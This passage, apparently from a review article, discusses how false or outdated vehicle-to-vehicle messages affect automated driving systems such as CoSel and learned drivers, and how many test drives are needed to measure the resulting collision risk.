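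The same rule would also make a car respond to false messages, though Li and colleagues did not test this. If the network gives a ghost pedestrian a 90 per cent probability of existing, and a proposed path leads straight through it, the path's safety probability is at most 0.1. The car would probably choose a slower option and brake for a pedestrian who does not exist. CoSel also treats some reports from other cars as certain. If a car reports that it is stationary, for example, CoSel accepts this until the next message, so a hidden car that falsely reported having stopped could seem harmless. CoSel does record which object and which sender led to each intervention, which would help investigators trace a false report.

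### What this implies for learned drivers

Timing should matter for learned drivers as it does for rule-based applications, because its effect depends on stopping distances and traffic rather than on software. A randomly timed fault will usually miss the few seconds in which the car has to decide. A learned driver that passes thousands of random fault tests may therefore still fail against an attacker who waits for the right moment.

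The finding that old messages are mostly harmless depends on an explicit age limit and an engineered fallback, so it does not extend as easily to learned detectors. The ones Guo and colleagues tested had to work with data up to a second old, and they lost most of the benefit of sharing. Engineers can add an age limit in front of a learned detector, but it will not reject a wrong position with a current timestamp.

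The harm a false message can do also depends on how strongly the driver relies on messages. A fair test should first remove true messages and measure how much worse the car drives. If its driving doesn't change, its tolerance of false messages shows little. If it drives much worse, it evidently uses the messages, and false ones are a serious risk. SafeCoop and the motorway-merging study both gave false data to learned drivers that respond to it, and the driving got worse.

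None of these studies combines a learned driver, false messages, a matching run with true information and enough drives to measure collisions reliably. In the 76 drives per condition described above, the collision rates were 28 per cent without a fault and 36 per cent with one. If these were the true rates, researchers would need about 540 independent drives per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the same routes with and without the fault would reduce that number, because a difficult route would then affect both runs equally.
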